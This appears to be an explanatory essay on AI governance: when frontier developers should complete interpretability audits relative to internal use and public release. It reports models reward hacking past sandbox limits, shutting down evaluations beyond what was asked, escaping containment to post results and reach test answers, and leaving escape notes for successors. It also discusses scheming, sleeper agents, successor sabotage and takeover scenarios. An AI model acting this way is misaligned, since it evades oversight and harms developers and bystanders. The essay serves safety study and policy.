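# Internal use of frontier AI models before release and the time left for interpretability audits

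## The stages of a model's life and the audits attached to them

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the limit of what the technology can do when it appears. Only a few companies build them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. By the time a model is released, the company's staff have usually been using it for a while to write code, run experiments and help build its successor. Companies also audit their models for dangerous traits, such as hidden goals or a readiness to deceive users. An audit that ends on release day is finished only after that internal work has been done. The right time to finish an audit depends on what happens to the model, and in what order, before anyone outside the company sees it.

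Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, is a convenient example because its *System Card* (2026) gives dates and procedures for steps that outsiders seldom hear about. A system card is a long document that developers publish with each major model to describe how they tested it.

### From pretraining to release

Training begins with pretraining, in which the developer has a neural network predict the next piece of text again and again across an enormous collection of documents. After each batch, an algorithm slightly adjusts the network's weights, the vast set of numbers it computes with, to improve the predictions. For Mythos Preview, the collection mixed public web text, public and private datasets, and synthetic text from other models. The resulting base model can continue almost any text but does not yet behave like an assistant. When Anthropic later looked for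 the origin of some overly aggressive behaviour in Mythos Preview, it found that much of it was already present in the base model.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, and a large part of it is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, such as fixing a bug. A grader, which can be a program, a person or another model, scores the result, and the training algorithm changes the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Many of these tasks are "agentic", meaning the model works through many steps with tools such as a command line or a web browser. It works inside a sandbox, an isolated computer that should have no connection to anything important.

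Scores measure what designers want only imperfectly, so a model can earn a high score in ways they did not intend, which researchers call reward hacking. Mythos Preview occasionally got around the network restrictions of its training sandbox and downloaded data that let it shortcut the task. Anthropic found attempts in about 0.05% of training episodes and successes in about 0.01%. A model can therefore gain limited access to the outside world during training, before any staff use it for work.

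During training, the developer saves copies of the model, called snapshots, and two snapshots from the same run can behave quite differently. The developer can also branch off variants. The most important is the "helpful-only" version, which lacks the usual training to refuse harmful requests. Most of the published tests of Mythos Preview concern the final snapshot, but the interpretability work used a variety of early versions, and Anthropic warns that the behaviour this work illustrates may not fully represent the final model. Any audit that starts before training ends has this problem, because training keeps changing the model.

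Testing begins before training ends. Anthropic runs automated behavioural tests at regular points during training, and it let staff use snapshots of earlier models as soon as those tests made them look ready. For Mythos Preview, it added a 24-hour period in which only a small group of testers could use the first deployable version. During that period, Anthropic kept the model out of agentic tools such as Claude Code, where it could read and edit files and run commands, while a team of alignment, interpretability and security staff ran roughly a dozen lightweight checks in parallel. Research leadership reviewed the resulting recommendation and lifted the restrictions, and the model opened for internal use on 24 February 2026.

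Whether the testers' 24 hours already counted as internal use depends on the definition. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a primer from the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, defines internal deployment as making a system available "for access and/or usage exclusively for the developing organization", which would include a tester's first query. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) uses nearly the same definition but adds that the system must be functioning, performing tasks and generating value. Legal definitions differ again. Kwon and Casper's narrower sense is more useful here because it separates real work for staff, which is internal use, from red-teaming sessions, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour.

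Internal use tends to widen gradually. Anthropic staff worked with a series of early versions of Mythos Preview, and the company changed the training several times because of how those versions behaved. Training, testing and real work therefore overlapped for weeks. Kwon and Casper expect this to be common, since an internal system has no customers who need a stable version and no release schedule that forces a pause. The developer can keep fine-tuning it and connecting it to other systems without reaching a natural stopping point.

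Release means making the model available outside the company, and it often comes in two steps. In a limited release, only selected partners get access. By 7 April, six weeks after opening Mythos Preview to its staff, Anthropic had offered it to organisations that maintain important software infrastructure, on terms that restrict its use to cybersecurity. Some outside pilot users had already tried earlier versions. In a public release, anyone can use the model through an app or through a programming interface (API) on which other companies build products. Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview publicly, largely because of its skill at finding and exploiting security holes. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, puts the internal period for the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini at "months", but gives no measurements.

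### What staff can do with a model that customers cannot

Customers use a model that the developer has trained to refuse certain requests. Filters check what goes in and out, and the interface meters and logs each call. Staff face far fewer restrictions. According to Kwon and Casper, employees may rewrite the system prompt (the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's first message), adjust the model's behavioural guidelines and connect it to other tools. They can also use the helpful-only version for research where refusals get in the way, and for some safety testing, since a model's refusal to answer a question about weapons does not show whether it could answer.

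The larger difference is in what the model can access and do. An internal model can have read access to the company's private code, write access to experimental code, and permission to launch training runs. It can also call on other AI systems, which can call on more, with few people watching the whole chain. A customer's chatbot cannot change the developer's production systems or start training the next model.

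When Stix and colleagues wrote in April 2025, how much of this access models actually had was mostly guesswork. They noted that there was no public evidence either way, and imagined models with access to computing clusters, training data and even the weights and oversight mechanisms of their successors. Companies have since disclosed some details. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. The company relies on sandboxes to contain a model during research, and on alignment tests and close monitoring of its behaviour during internal deployment. The method changes because the model's access changes. According to the summary of that post in IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese technology news report, OpenAI's frontier training environments have no live internet connection, but staff can give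 a model in internal use access to the wider internet and the company's Slack messages, code repositories and internal infrastructure.

In one incident at Anthropic, a researcher asked an early version of Mythos Preview to stop a single evaluation job that was no longer producing useful results. The model shut down all similar evaluations, including every other user's, despite specific warnings to be careful. This was disruptive but nothing like the scenarios that most worry Stix and colleagues, and neither company describes giving a model control over its own weights or oversight. Still, the same mistake in a customer's account would have damaged only what the customer had connected to the model.

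### Behavioural tests and interpretability audits

An audit here is a structured examination of a model to answer a stated question, such as whether the model has hidden goals. The developer may do it alone or with outsiders. Anthropic's alignment assessment of Mythos Preview, its overall study of whether the model acts as intended, combined many audits of roughly two kinds: some examined the model's behavior and others its internal workings.

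A behavioural test belongs to the former group. The tester puts the model in a situation, records what it writes or does, and scores the record. In Anthropic's broadest test of this kind, the automated behavioural audit, other AI models do most of the work. An "investigator" model receives one of about 1,150 scenario descriptions, most of them written by people, and plays it out. It can write the system prompt, impersonate the user, invent the results of tool calls, and rewind the conversation to try another line. A separate "judge" model then scores the tested model's behaviour on several dozen dimensions. Each tested model goes through 2,300 of these sessions.

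Rare behaviour is hard to catch this way. If a model misbehaves in one session out of 10,000, independently each time, the chance that 2,300 sessions contain no instance is 0.9999^2,300, or about 79%. A well-written scenario should provoke the behaviour more often than ordinary work does, but it is difficult to know in advance by how much. The other difficulty is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is in a test, because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than elsewhere. Anthropic found signs of such recognition in about 29% of the transcripts from its main behavioural suite. It needed interpretability methods to get that figure, since a model can recognise a test without writing anything about it.

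An interpretability audit looks for such things in the model's internal computations. As a model processes text, every layer of the network produces long lists of numbers, called activations, which carry information about what the model is representing, including information that never reaches the output. People can't read these numbers directly, so researchers have built tools to translate them.

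- A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on activations from labelled examples, say honest and dishonest answers, so that it can flag the same pattern in new text.
- A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite each set of activations as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary of "features". Many features turn out to match a recognisable concept, such as bypassing security, and the method also goes by the name of dictionary learning.
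- Steering means adding a chosen pattern to the activations while the model runs and observing whether its behaviour changes. This helps to separate patterns that cause a behaviour from patterns that merely accompany it.
- An activation verbalizer is a model that researchers have trained to take in activations and describe their content in plain language. It can invent details, so Anthropic gives most weight to concepts that keep turning up across neighbouring positions in the text.

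Auditors often use interpretability tools to choose which transcripts to read. During the post-training of Mythos Preview, Anthropic periodically sampled transcripts and measured how strongly features linked to deception, reward hacking, evaluation awareness and similar concepts activated in each. It flagged a transcript when the peak activation reached the 99th percentile of a reference set. Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into groups, the team dropped groups with an innocent explanation (a deception feature also activates when a model merely reads about deception), and researchers read the most worrying transcripts themselves. In one episode found this way, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched the file system for files about how its task would be scored. The search commands were visible in the transcript, and the feature's activation gave researchers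 a reason to pick that transcript over the many others.

Anthropic could not build these tools until the model was fairly far along, because it trained its sparse autoencoder on a snapshot from post-training and made its verbalizer by giving an earlier version of Mythos Preview extra training. Interpretability work can still begin before training ends. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that researchers from Goodfire, an interpretability company, are to analyse OpenAI's models during training runs.

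After an audit, somebody still has to argue from its findings to a decision. A safety case is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a specific activity with a specific model is acceptably safe. Aviation and nuclear power use safety cases. A case for letting twenty testers question a model does little to justify giving the same model write access to the company's code. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a post from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI treats full safety cases as something to work towards, because new and unforeseen behaviour at each level of capability makes the rigour of aviation hard to match.

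### How the position of the gate changes the time available

A gate is a point that a model may not pass until stated checks are complete. Where it stands determines the assurance window, the time between the first snapshot worth auditing and the gate. If that snapshot exists on day *s*, the gate stands on day *g* and the audit takes *d* days, the audit can finish only if

*g* − *s* ≥ *d*.

Moving the gate a day earlier leaves one day less for the audit but doesn't reduce the time the audit needs. For Mythos Preview, the dedicated window before internal use was 24 hours. It would have been about six weeks longer if the same checks had been required only before the limited release. Anthropic's complete alignment assessment took many hundreds of hours of expert time, which fits into a day only if a great many experts work at once. Some steps also have to follow others. For example, researchers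 can't study the features of a sparse autoencoder until it has finished training.

A developer that wants a long audit completed before internal use can begin it on an earlier snapshot, but that snapshot differs from the model staff will use. The developer can instead withhold the finished model from staff until the audit is done, which leaves them without its best tool for that time.

There are three main proposals for when developers should have to complete an audit. They could complete the full audit by release, using the period of internal use to carry it out. They could complete it before internal use, so that staff don't use the model for real work until the audit is done. Or they could split the audit into stages that begin during training, with separate approvals for continuing a training run, first use by staff, each wider set of permissions, and release.

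## The case for completing the full audit at public release

Under a release gate, staff can use a new model while auditors are still examining it, but the public cannot use it until the audit is finished. The most practical reason to choose this rule is that it gives auditors more time. Anthropic had a day for the checks it ran before opening Mythos Preview to its staff. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later wrote that the company held Mythos back from February to June, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post that is otherwise very critical of him. Interpretability work that has to be done in sequence fits far more easily into four months than into a day.

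### Why release is a sensible deadline

A release multiplies the number of people using a model and gives outsiders their first chance to abuse it. Suppose that a model does something harmful in one session out of a million. If staff run 20,000 sessions a day, that happens about once in 50 days. If the public runs 20 million, it happens 20 times a day. Employees also have little reason to ask their own company's model for help with a cyberattack, and the company knows who they are. In autumn 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models because of worries about outsiders. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reported that the company's misuse classifiers, the filters that look for dangerous requests, fell short of its own standard. These session counts leave out severity, though, and one bad session with write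 access to the company's code can do more damage than one in a customer's chat window.

Auditing the final version also avoids disputes about whether the auditors examined the right model. OpenAI faced such a dispute in April 2025, when people involved in its safety testing spoke to the Financial Times. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* summarises the newspaper's report. Testers had been working on "checkpoints", or snapshots of the models, which a former technical employee called bad practice. OpenAI answered that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the models it released. That may well have been true, but someone has to establish it again for each model unless the auditors examine the released version.

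Outsiders can also see a release. A journalist can check the date, customers can query the model, and a regulator can ask for the safety report that should have come with it. But outsiders can't see when a training run starts. Tech Trenches makes this complaint about Anthropic's decision to postpone pretraining of its next model from November to January, since nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see training start. Even so, outsiders can't judge from a release alone whether the audit before it was any good. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi accepts that the major developers already test their models before release but doubts that the tests are effective.

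In the meantime, a company can monitor its own staff's use of a model more closely than it can monitor millions of customers, and it can intervene faster. OpenAI has built what it calls a Control Room, which, according to IT之家, can cut off further model output in research workloads within 35 seconds of a stop instruction. The control is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so research projects don't each have to build their own. The 35 seconds don't include the time it takes to notice that something is wrong. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* puts the extra computing needed for safety monitoring during development at 20%.

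Finally, internal use produces evidence that a test suite can't. Staff give a model long, messy jobs in real codebases, and a model has less reason to suspect a test when the job is real. Such evidence led Anthropic to change the training of Mythos Preview. Staff can also use the new model in the audit, as Anthropic did when it had Claude sort the flagged transcripts. If a company kept its new model from its safety researchers until the audit ended, they would have to do the audit with the previous generation's tools. The weakness of relying on internal use is that staff learn about a dangerous trait by running into it, and METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, objects that serious harm can occur before release.

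### How testing time shrank under a release gate

Developers settled on release as the main deadline when they wrote their first safety policies. In a paper for the November 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, OpenAI described its existing safety work as taking place "both before and after deployment". A month later it published its Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities. In a later account of its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) said the framework guides "safe deployment". Deployment can cover internal use too, but the testing that OpenAI reported in those years led up to launches. For GPT-4o, launched in 2024, more than 100 outside red teamers from 29 countries had access to snapshots for several months beforehand, according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*.

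OpenAI's revised policy of April 2025 kept deployment as the usual point by which safeguards must be in place. Under *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model with "High" capability, meaning that it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, needs adequate safeguards before deployment. A model with "Critical" capability, which could open up entirely new routes to severe harm, also needs them during development. Anthropic's advocacy also focused on release. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that the company "has long advocated" risk assessments for commercially released models. As late as June 2026, in a passage of *Policy on the AI Exponential* quoted by readers on Hacker News, he likened frontier models to airplanes and called for a power to block or reverse the release of unsafe ones. By November he wanted the law to require assessments when training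 and internal use begin, and OpenAI had proposed safety documentation before training runs continue.

How much testing a model gets at a release gate depends on how long the developer is willing to wait. The people who spoke to the Financial Times said that GPT-4, released in 2023, had six months of safety testing, while testers had only days for o3, a much more capable model. They also described less thorough work and too few resources. One of the tests that suffered involves fine-tuning, in which testers give a model extra training on a narrow subject, such as biology, to find out how much it could help someone build a weapon after similar training. OpenAI had run this kind of test only on older models. Its safety report for o3-mini included a fine-tuning result for GPT-4o but none for the newer models.

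OpenAI said that automation had made testing more efficient, and Johannes Heidecke, who leads its safety systems, thought the company had balanced speed and thoroughness well. Their view has some merit. In its policy update that month, OpenAI pointed out that it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so it needed evaluations that could keep up. Automation lets a developer run thousands of behavioural tests overnight, but it helps less with work that people have to do in sequence, such as reading a suspicious transcript, forming a hypothesis and designing the next experiment. The figures of six months and a few days are also rough recollections, probably of somewhat different things, but the gap between them is too large for that to explain all of it.

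This drop happened while release was the deadline. In the inequality for the assurance window, a release gate gives auditors a late *g*, but the company chooses *g*, and a company in a hurry can move it earlier until the window is no longer than the one before internal use.

Later figures measure how long developers held a model back, and the delays are longer for the models that worried developers most. Mythos was held back for four months. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI stopped the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September 2026 after its researchers raised safety concerns. OpenAI wanted more time to meet its own safety criteria, and the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, went on sale for professional use on 17 November, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). The 50 days between those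 dates do not measure how long testers spent on the model.

### What an earlier gate would cost

If staff have to wait for the audit, the company goes without the model's help until the audit ends, including its help in building the next model. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) how much a wait between finishing a model and using it for AI research would delay automation. A 14-day wait, applied throughout the period of rapid progress he expects, would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The 60- to 90-day wait that Amodei wants legislators to impose would delay them by about two months and by three and a half to five months, respectively. These are medians of very wide distributions from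 a model of a future that may not happen. Lifland considers the delay a benefit because he wants AI research to slow down, but a company trying to stay ahead would consider it a drawback.

How much that delay matters depends on the competition. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei believes the leading American companies are often only a few months apart and that Chinese models trail American ones by six to twelve months. A developer that spent 90 days on an audit before letting staff use its model could lose most of its lead over a domestic rival. The risk of being overtaken affects release gates too. In its 2025 policy, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it would first confirm that the risks had changed, say so publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger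 than the competitor's. According to the Greek technology news site InfoCom, OpenAI has more recently argued that common standards would let companies take precautions without falling behind. If every American developer faced the same internal-use gate, much of the competition argument would disappear, but the concern about Chinese developers would remain.

The harm to safety research looks easier to avoid. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait during which it won't use a model that advances the frontier to research more capable successors. Models that it has judged safe for internal use remain available for safety and security work, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), a Japanese news report. So a company can keep a model out of capabilities research without taking it away from its safety team. However, Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself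 decides which projects count as safety work. Such an exemption is also possible only when the gate restricts particular uses. If no one may use the model before the full audit ends, safety researchers have to wait too.

Developers accepted several delays in 2026, which gives some idea of how much delay they can bear. On 20 September a model in training at OpenAI exploited a flaw in the company's configuration of DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, and two months later it was selling GPT-6.2 Astra. It has since said that such pauses put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it decided to pause without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards.

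Anthropic's best-known delay is a poor test of delaying deployment, because the six-week delay applied to the start of pretraining. Several headlines, including the one on Nolan (2026), *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, presented it as a pause in releases. Smaller-scale research continued, and the company moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Lifland estimates that the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, perhaps slightly more. The company had also released new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November. Amodei mentioned a more relevant case that got less attention, in which Anthropic delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model and limited its use while the company continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. He described such holds, along with delays to commercial releases, as costly.

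Stock prices don't help much in judging the cost. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning of the November announcement, but an index provider was adding the company to its indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy. A week earlier, the shares had fallen below their initial offering price in early trading on the day Axios published a report about uncontrollable unreleased models.

These cases make it hard to argue that any delay is ruinous. They are much weaker evidence about a rule that would keep every new model from staff for two or three months, since no developer has tried such a rule. Delaying only the public release can also set a developer back. By Amodei's account, Anthropic probably gave up much of a several-month lead by keeping Mythos from the public, even though its staff had the model throughout.

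### The gap between staff and the public

*Beware delaying public deployment*, an AI Futures Notes essay from the AI Futures Project, discusses another consequence of keeping a model from the public while staff keep using it. The essay starts from a simplified account of how an AI system might seize power. A company uses a model for AI research, and the model helps build a more capable successor, which the company releases. If the successor is both able and inclined to take over, it does so at that point. Otherwise, the company uses it to help build the next model, and the cycle repeats.

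The author argues against relying on a release gate, even though the disaster in this story follows a release, because the successor's goals depend on the goals of the model that built it. By the time auditors examine the dangerous model at release, the best opportunity to influence it has passed. A system capable of taking over might behave well during an audit, outmanoeuvre the people who want to hold it back, or escape. The company would also be under great pressure by then to release something so useful.

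Delaying public release also has drawbacks for everyone else. Politicians, researchers and the public form their views of AI from models that are months out of date. Only a small group of people can use the most capable systems, so outsiders can't use them for safety research or defence. The author recommends not delaying public release unless the company also slows development and internal use, but warns that this recommendation could easily change.

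A long audit makes this problem worse. Suppose that staff get the model on day *i*. Under a release gate the public can't have it until an audit that starts on day *s* has run for *d* days, so the company has it to itself for at least

*s* + *d* − *i* days.

If staff get the model a day after the snapshot and the audit takes 90 days, a release gate means the public gets the model at least 89 days after staff do, and each extra day of auditing adds a day to that gap. Under an internal-use gate, staff also wait for the audit, so the company could in principle release the model to staff and the public on the same day. The extra time that makes a release gate attractive is therefore time in which only the company has the model.

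Someone who mainly fears misuse can reasonably accept that. The essay concedes that holding back a model probably reduces the risk of misuse in the short term, and that the effect over one to five years is unclear. The author thinks Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it, but this view depends on the judgement that models at that level pose little risk of catastrophe. A reader more worried about criminals using its hacking skills will reach a different conclusion. Public release also helps rival developers, who can use the model in their research or train their systems on its outputs. The author calls this plausibly the biggest downside of releasing early, though not big enough to change the conclusion. Giving access to selected partners would help a little, but the author guesses that it would miss most of the benefits of a public release.

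The essay therefore leaves room for a release gate with a short audit or with real limits on internal use. Its argument is much harder to answer when a company lets staff use a model freely for months while the public waits. By November 2026, that situation was no longer hypothetical. Unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly far more capable than the public ones, according to Business Today's account of an Axios report that drew on more than two dozen people familiar with discussions at the companies. Some of those discussions concerned whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. Anthropic told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. A company that never released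 such a model would never have to complete an audit due at release.

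## The case for completing audits before internal use

If an audit is due before internal use, a company can't avoid it by never releasing the model. The argument for this rule has five steps:

1. A model can cause serious harm before release. Someone may steal it, an employee may misuse it, or it may act against the company's intentions while it works.
2. Inside the company, a model has fewer safeguards and more access than a released model.
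3. A model that writes research code can influence its successors and the tools that staff later use to audit them.
4. An audit can detect the danger, and the company would act on the result.
5. Precautions that let staff use the model in the meantime, such as monitoring and restricted permissions, would leave too much risk.

If all five claims hold, the company should complete the audit before internal use. Published work mostly defends the claims about harm, access and influence. Much less of it addresses whether the audit would work or whether lighter precautions would be enough.

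### Harm before release

METR's January 2025 post *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* made this case early. At the time, developers' safety policies and much of the work of outside evaluators, including METR, focused on testing before public release. METR compares this with crash tests for cars and choking tests for toys, which make sense because those products mainly endanger the people who buy them. The same approach suits AI if the danger comes from malicious customers or mass adoption. But a powerful model can also endanger people who never use it, just because a company possesses it or works with it. METR compares such models with dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, where strict security starts long before anyone uses the results.

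An audit before release comes too late to prevent earlier theft of a model, but an audit before internal use doesn't prevent theft either. METR notes that a company can end the risks of internal use by stopping that use, whereas the weights can be stolen for as long as they exist. A model awaiting its audit is stored on the same servers as one in use. Oscar Delaney and Ashwin Acharya argued in a commentary for AI Frontiers that a rival who wants to reach the frontier has to steal a model before its release. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) think that stealing an internal model is probably no easier than stealing a released one, and possibly harder. These views are compatible, since an unreleased model can be worth more to a thief without being easier to steal.

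In either case the remedy is stronger security. The research organisation RAND grades AI security on a five-level scale, and Google described its own security as in line with level 2 in its documentation for Gemini 2.5. Stix and colleagues want at least level 4 by the time internal models can replace a top AI researcher. An audit helps only indirectly, by showing how much security a model needs.

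Misuse by employees also gives little reason to look for hidden goals. An employee who uses a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack is relying on its obedience. Before giving employees such a model, the company needs to know what it can do and limit who can use it. An interpretability audit would be relevant in one case that Stix and colleagues mention, in which an employee could tamper with training so that later models stay loyal to that employee.

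An alignment audit is meant to find misaligned models, whose goals differ from those their developers intended. METR's examples of the danger are a model that sabotages research, copies its weights to outside computers or persuades people to help it. These were mostly hypothetical in January 2025, but Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*, from July 2026, describes two real incidents. In one, OpenAI had told an unreleased model to keep its benchmark results private, but the model hacked its way onto the internet and posted them on the code-sharing site GitHub. OpenAI withdrew the model, improved its safeguards and returned it to internal use. An earlier audit might have prevented the incident if it had found the model's tendency to act this way.

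In the other incident, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of a guardrail-free version of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. The models escaped from their isolated environment and broke into a database at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools, where they could find answers to the test. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Transformer it was like a new airplane falling on bystanders during a test flight. An internal-use gate wouldn't have helped, because companies run such tests before a model passes the gate. Longer audits mean more testing, so they also need strong containment.

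### Access, safeguards and outside scrutiny

Kwon and Casper explain that a company can accept the risk of weaker safeguards in return for better performance because it knows its employees and controls their work environment. Stix and colleagues add that a company gets a better product and reputation from making a released model safer, but gains less from making an internal tool safer. Since safeguards often reduce capability, staff may want weaker ones.

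Internal systems also attract less scrutiny. Kwon and Casper point out that internal use produces none of the complaints, outside research or press reports that often push companies to improve released models, even though decisions about internal systems shape later public models.

They also describe a difficulty with finishing audits in advance. When an internal model can call other models and change the code they rely on, the system's boundaries are hard to define, and several models working together can behave in ways that none of them does alone. Auditors who examine one model before staff start using it won't see that behaviour.

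Apollo Research's *Misaligned AI as a new insider risk* likens a misaligned model with authorised access to a disloyal employee, who can leak, sabotage or steal using permissions the organisation granted. The comparison supports checking a model before giving it sensitive access, but it doesn't obviously support withholding it from all internal use. An employer can start a new employee on harmless work during a background check, and a company can do the same with a model if it can separate harmless work from the rest.

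### Influence on successors and on later audits

The strongest reason to audit a model before internal use is that its influence may outlast its use. Stix and colleagues are especially worried about scheming, in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals that its developers did not intend. If a company unknowingly gave a scheming model work on its next system, the model could poison the training data or plant a back door, a hidden flaw that someone can exploit later. The successor would appear safe because staff wouldn't know what to look for, and the company might then give it more work and less supervision. Acharya and Delaney call this "successor sabotage" in *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, a 2025 report for IAPS.

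Their commentary for AI Frontiers cites evidence that parts of this scenario are technically possible. In 2024, researchers built "sleeper agent" models that passed safety tests but misbehaved under specific conditions. A 2023 study showed that as few as 100 poisoned training examples could manipulate a model's output. In both cases, people did the sabotage. Transformer cites a Reuters report that an internally deployed OpenAI model left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how agents could escape the company's constraints. This is closer to the feared scenario, though leaving notes is much less serious than corrupting a successor's training. Researchers worry most about less conspicuous sabotage, such as a slightly altered number in an experiment whose correct result nobody knows.

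If a model helps build or run the tools that auditors will use on it, the auditors may be relying on the system they are auditing. Requiring an audit before internal use forces them to work with an older model that has already passed its audit, which makes the work slower but the evidence more independent.

A simple calculation shows what the choice depends on. Let *p* be the chance that the model has a dangerous trait, *q* the chance that an audit detects it, *h* the average harm that such a model does per day of use, and *c* the cost of a day without the model. If the audit misses the trait, waiting only postpones the harm, so waiting is worthwhile when

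*p* × *q* × *h* > *c*.

The length of the audit does not affect the comparison, because each extra day of waiting adds the same amount to both sides, although a longer audit may detect more. Good monitoring lowers *h* and weakens the case for waiting. Outsiders bear part of *h* while the company bears most of *c*, so a company left to itself will tend to wait too little. But harm to successor models does not build up evenly. A model that answers staff emails for a month may do no lasting damage, while one that spends a day changing the next model's training data may do a great deal.

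### What METR and Apollo Research recommend

METR's demand is modest compared with its argument. It says that "at a minimum" developers should test for dangerous capabilities before "widespread internal usage". These tests measure what a model can do, such as help build a weapon, but not whether it has hidden goals. METR also wants developers to forecast the capabilities of future models and avoid building any that their safeguards can't handle. It wants them to secure the weights of existing models before developing more powerful ones, monitor internal use better, publish their policies for making these decisions, and protect whistleblowers. METR still thinks testing before release is probably necessary, but it wants these neglected measures to get more attention.

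The Apollo Research report by Stix and colleagues, published three months later, proposes more, though only for highly advanced systems with broad capabilities. Developers would extend their existing safety policies to internal models and define "tripwires", conditions under which they must take precautions chosen in advance. A new Internal Deployment Team would test each such model before staff could use it, then report to an oversight board. Stix and colleagues suggest including outside experts on the board, and possibly government officials later. The board would decide whether staff could use the model, who would get access and for what purpose. Selected security researchers might get full access, and sales staff little or none. Access would narrow as models became more capable.

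Stix and colleagues put scheming evaluations first because a scheming model could undermine the other tests, for example by hiding its knowledge of biological weapons to avoid extra restrictions. They want qualified experts to carry out these evaluations before internal use. They also want companies to prepare a system card before internal deployment and, in some circumstances, to share a safety case with government agencies. Other measures, such as limits on how much critical code a model can write on its own, would continue after approval.

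Stix and colleagues admit that a consistently scheming system would be hard to detect. They expect companies will eventually have to test their safeguards on the assumption that such a system has passed the scheming evaluations and is trying to defeat the safeguards. If the safeguards hold, staff could safely use a model whose goals nobody has established, and there would be much less reason to finish an alignment audit first. If they fail, the company has to rely on an evaluation that a scheming model can probably pass.

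### Whether the argument requires an interpretability audit

Neither proposal requires an interpretability audit to be finished before internal use. Stix and colleagues would give outside experts adequate time, the ability to fine-tune a model, and access to its written reasoning. Their list does not include access to the model's activations.

Delaney and colleagues come closest to the stronger demand. They want a developer to write a risk report whenever it puts a substantially more capable or riskier model into internal use, arguing that this use is safe. The report would cover the model's means, motive and opportunity for harm. Evidence about motive would come from interpretability results, logs of past misbehaviour, incidents of reward hacking, and honeypot tests, in which a model gets an apparent chance to misbehave unobserved.

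This scheme also shows why the argument doesn't always require an interpretability audit. Harm requires means, motive and opportunity together, so a company with weak evidence about a model's motives can still make it safe to use by restricting what it can reach. Most other proposals from 2026 are similarly broad. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) lists model alignment, the monitoring of internal agents and the controls on their permissions as subjects for outside assessors to examine. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that audits should cover internal deployment, information security and how companies make safety decisions. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has called for safety cases by first use, but a safety case can rest on several kinds of evidence.

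The case for finishing an interpretability audit before internal use depends on three premises. The first is that behavioural tests aren't enough, which is plausible when a model can tell it is being tested. The second is that interpretability can provide what those tests lack in the time available. The third is that the company can't limit the model's opportunities to cause harm without losing the benefit of using it. This third premise is often false for a model that drafts documents, but it is much more likely to be true for one that does AI research, which needs access to code, computing power and experimental results to be useful.

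### Narrower gates and the problem of a changing model

Even a thorough audit covers only the version that auditors examined, and the company may keep changing the model. Kwon and Casper point out that further training on the company's own code would make a model much better at navigating the company's systems. Staff may also split it into several variants and develop them separately. Each change may seem too small to justify a new audit. If a company updated a model every day and each update had an independent 0.5% chance of introducing a dangerous trait, the chance that at least one of the first 30 updates did so would be 1 − 0.995^30, or about 14%.

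The company could use only the audited version, but then it would lose the improvements. It could also rely more on precautions that remain useful when the model changes. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) argues that audits of models give the most direct insight into dangerous capabilities, while audits of systems and governance give broader and more durable coverage. A rule that no model may start a large training run without human approval still works after 30 updates. The rule doesn't help anyone learn the model's goals, but it reduces the damage that bad goals can do.

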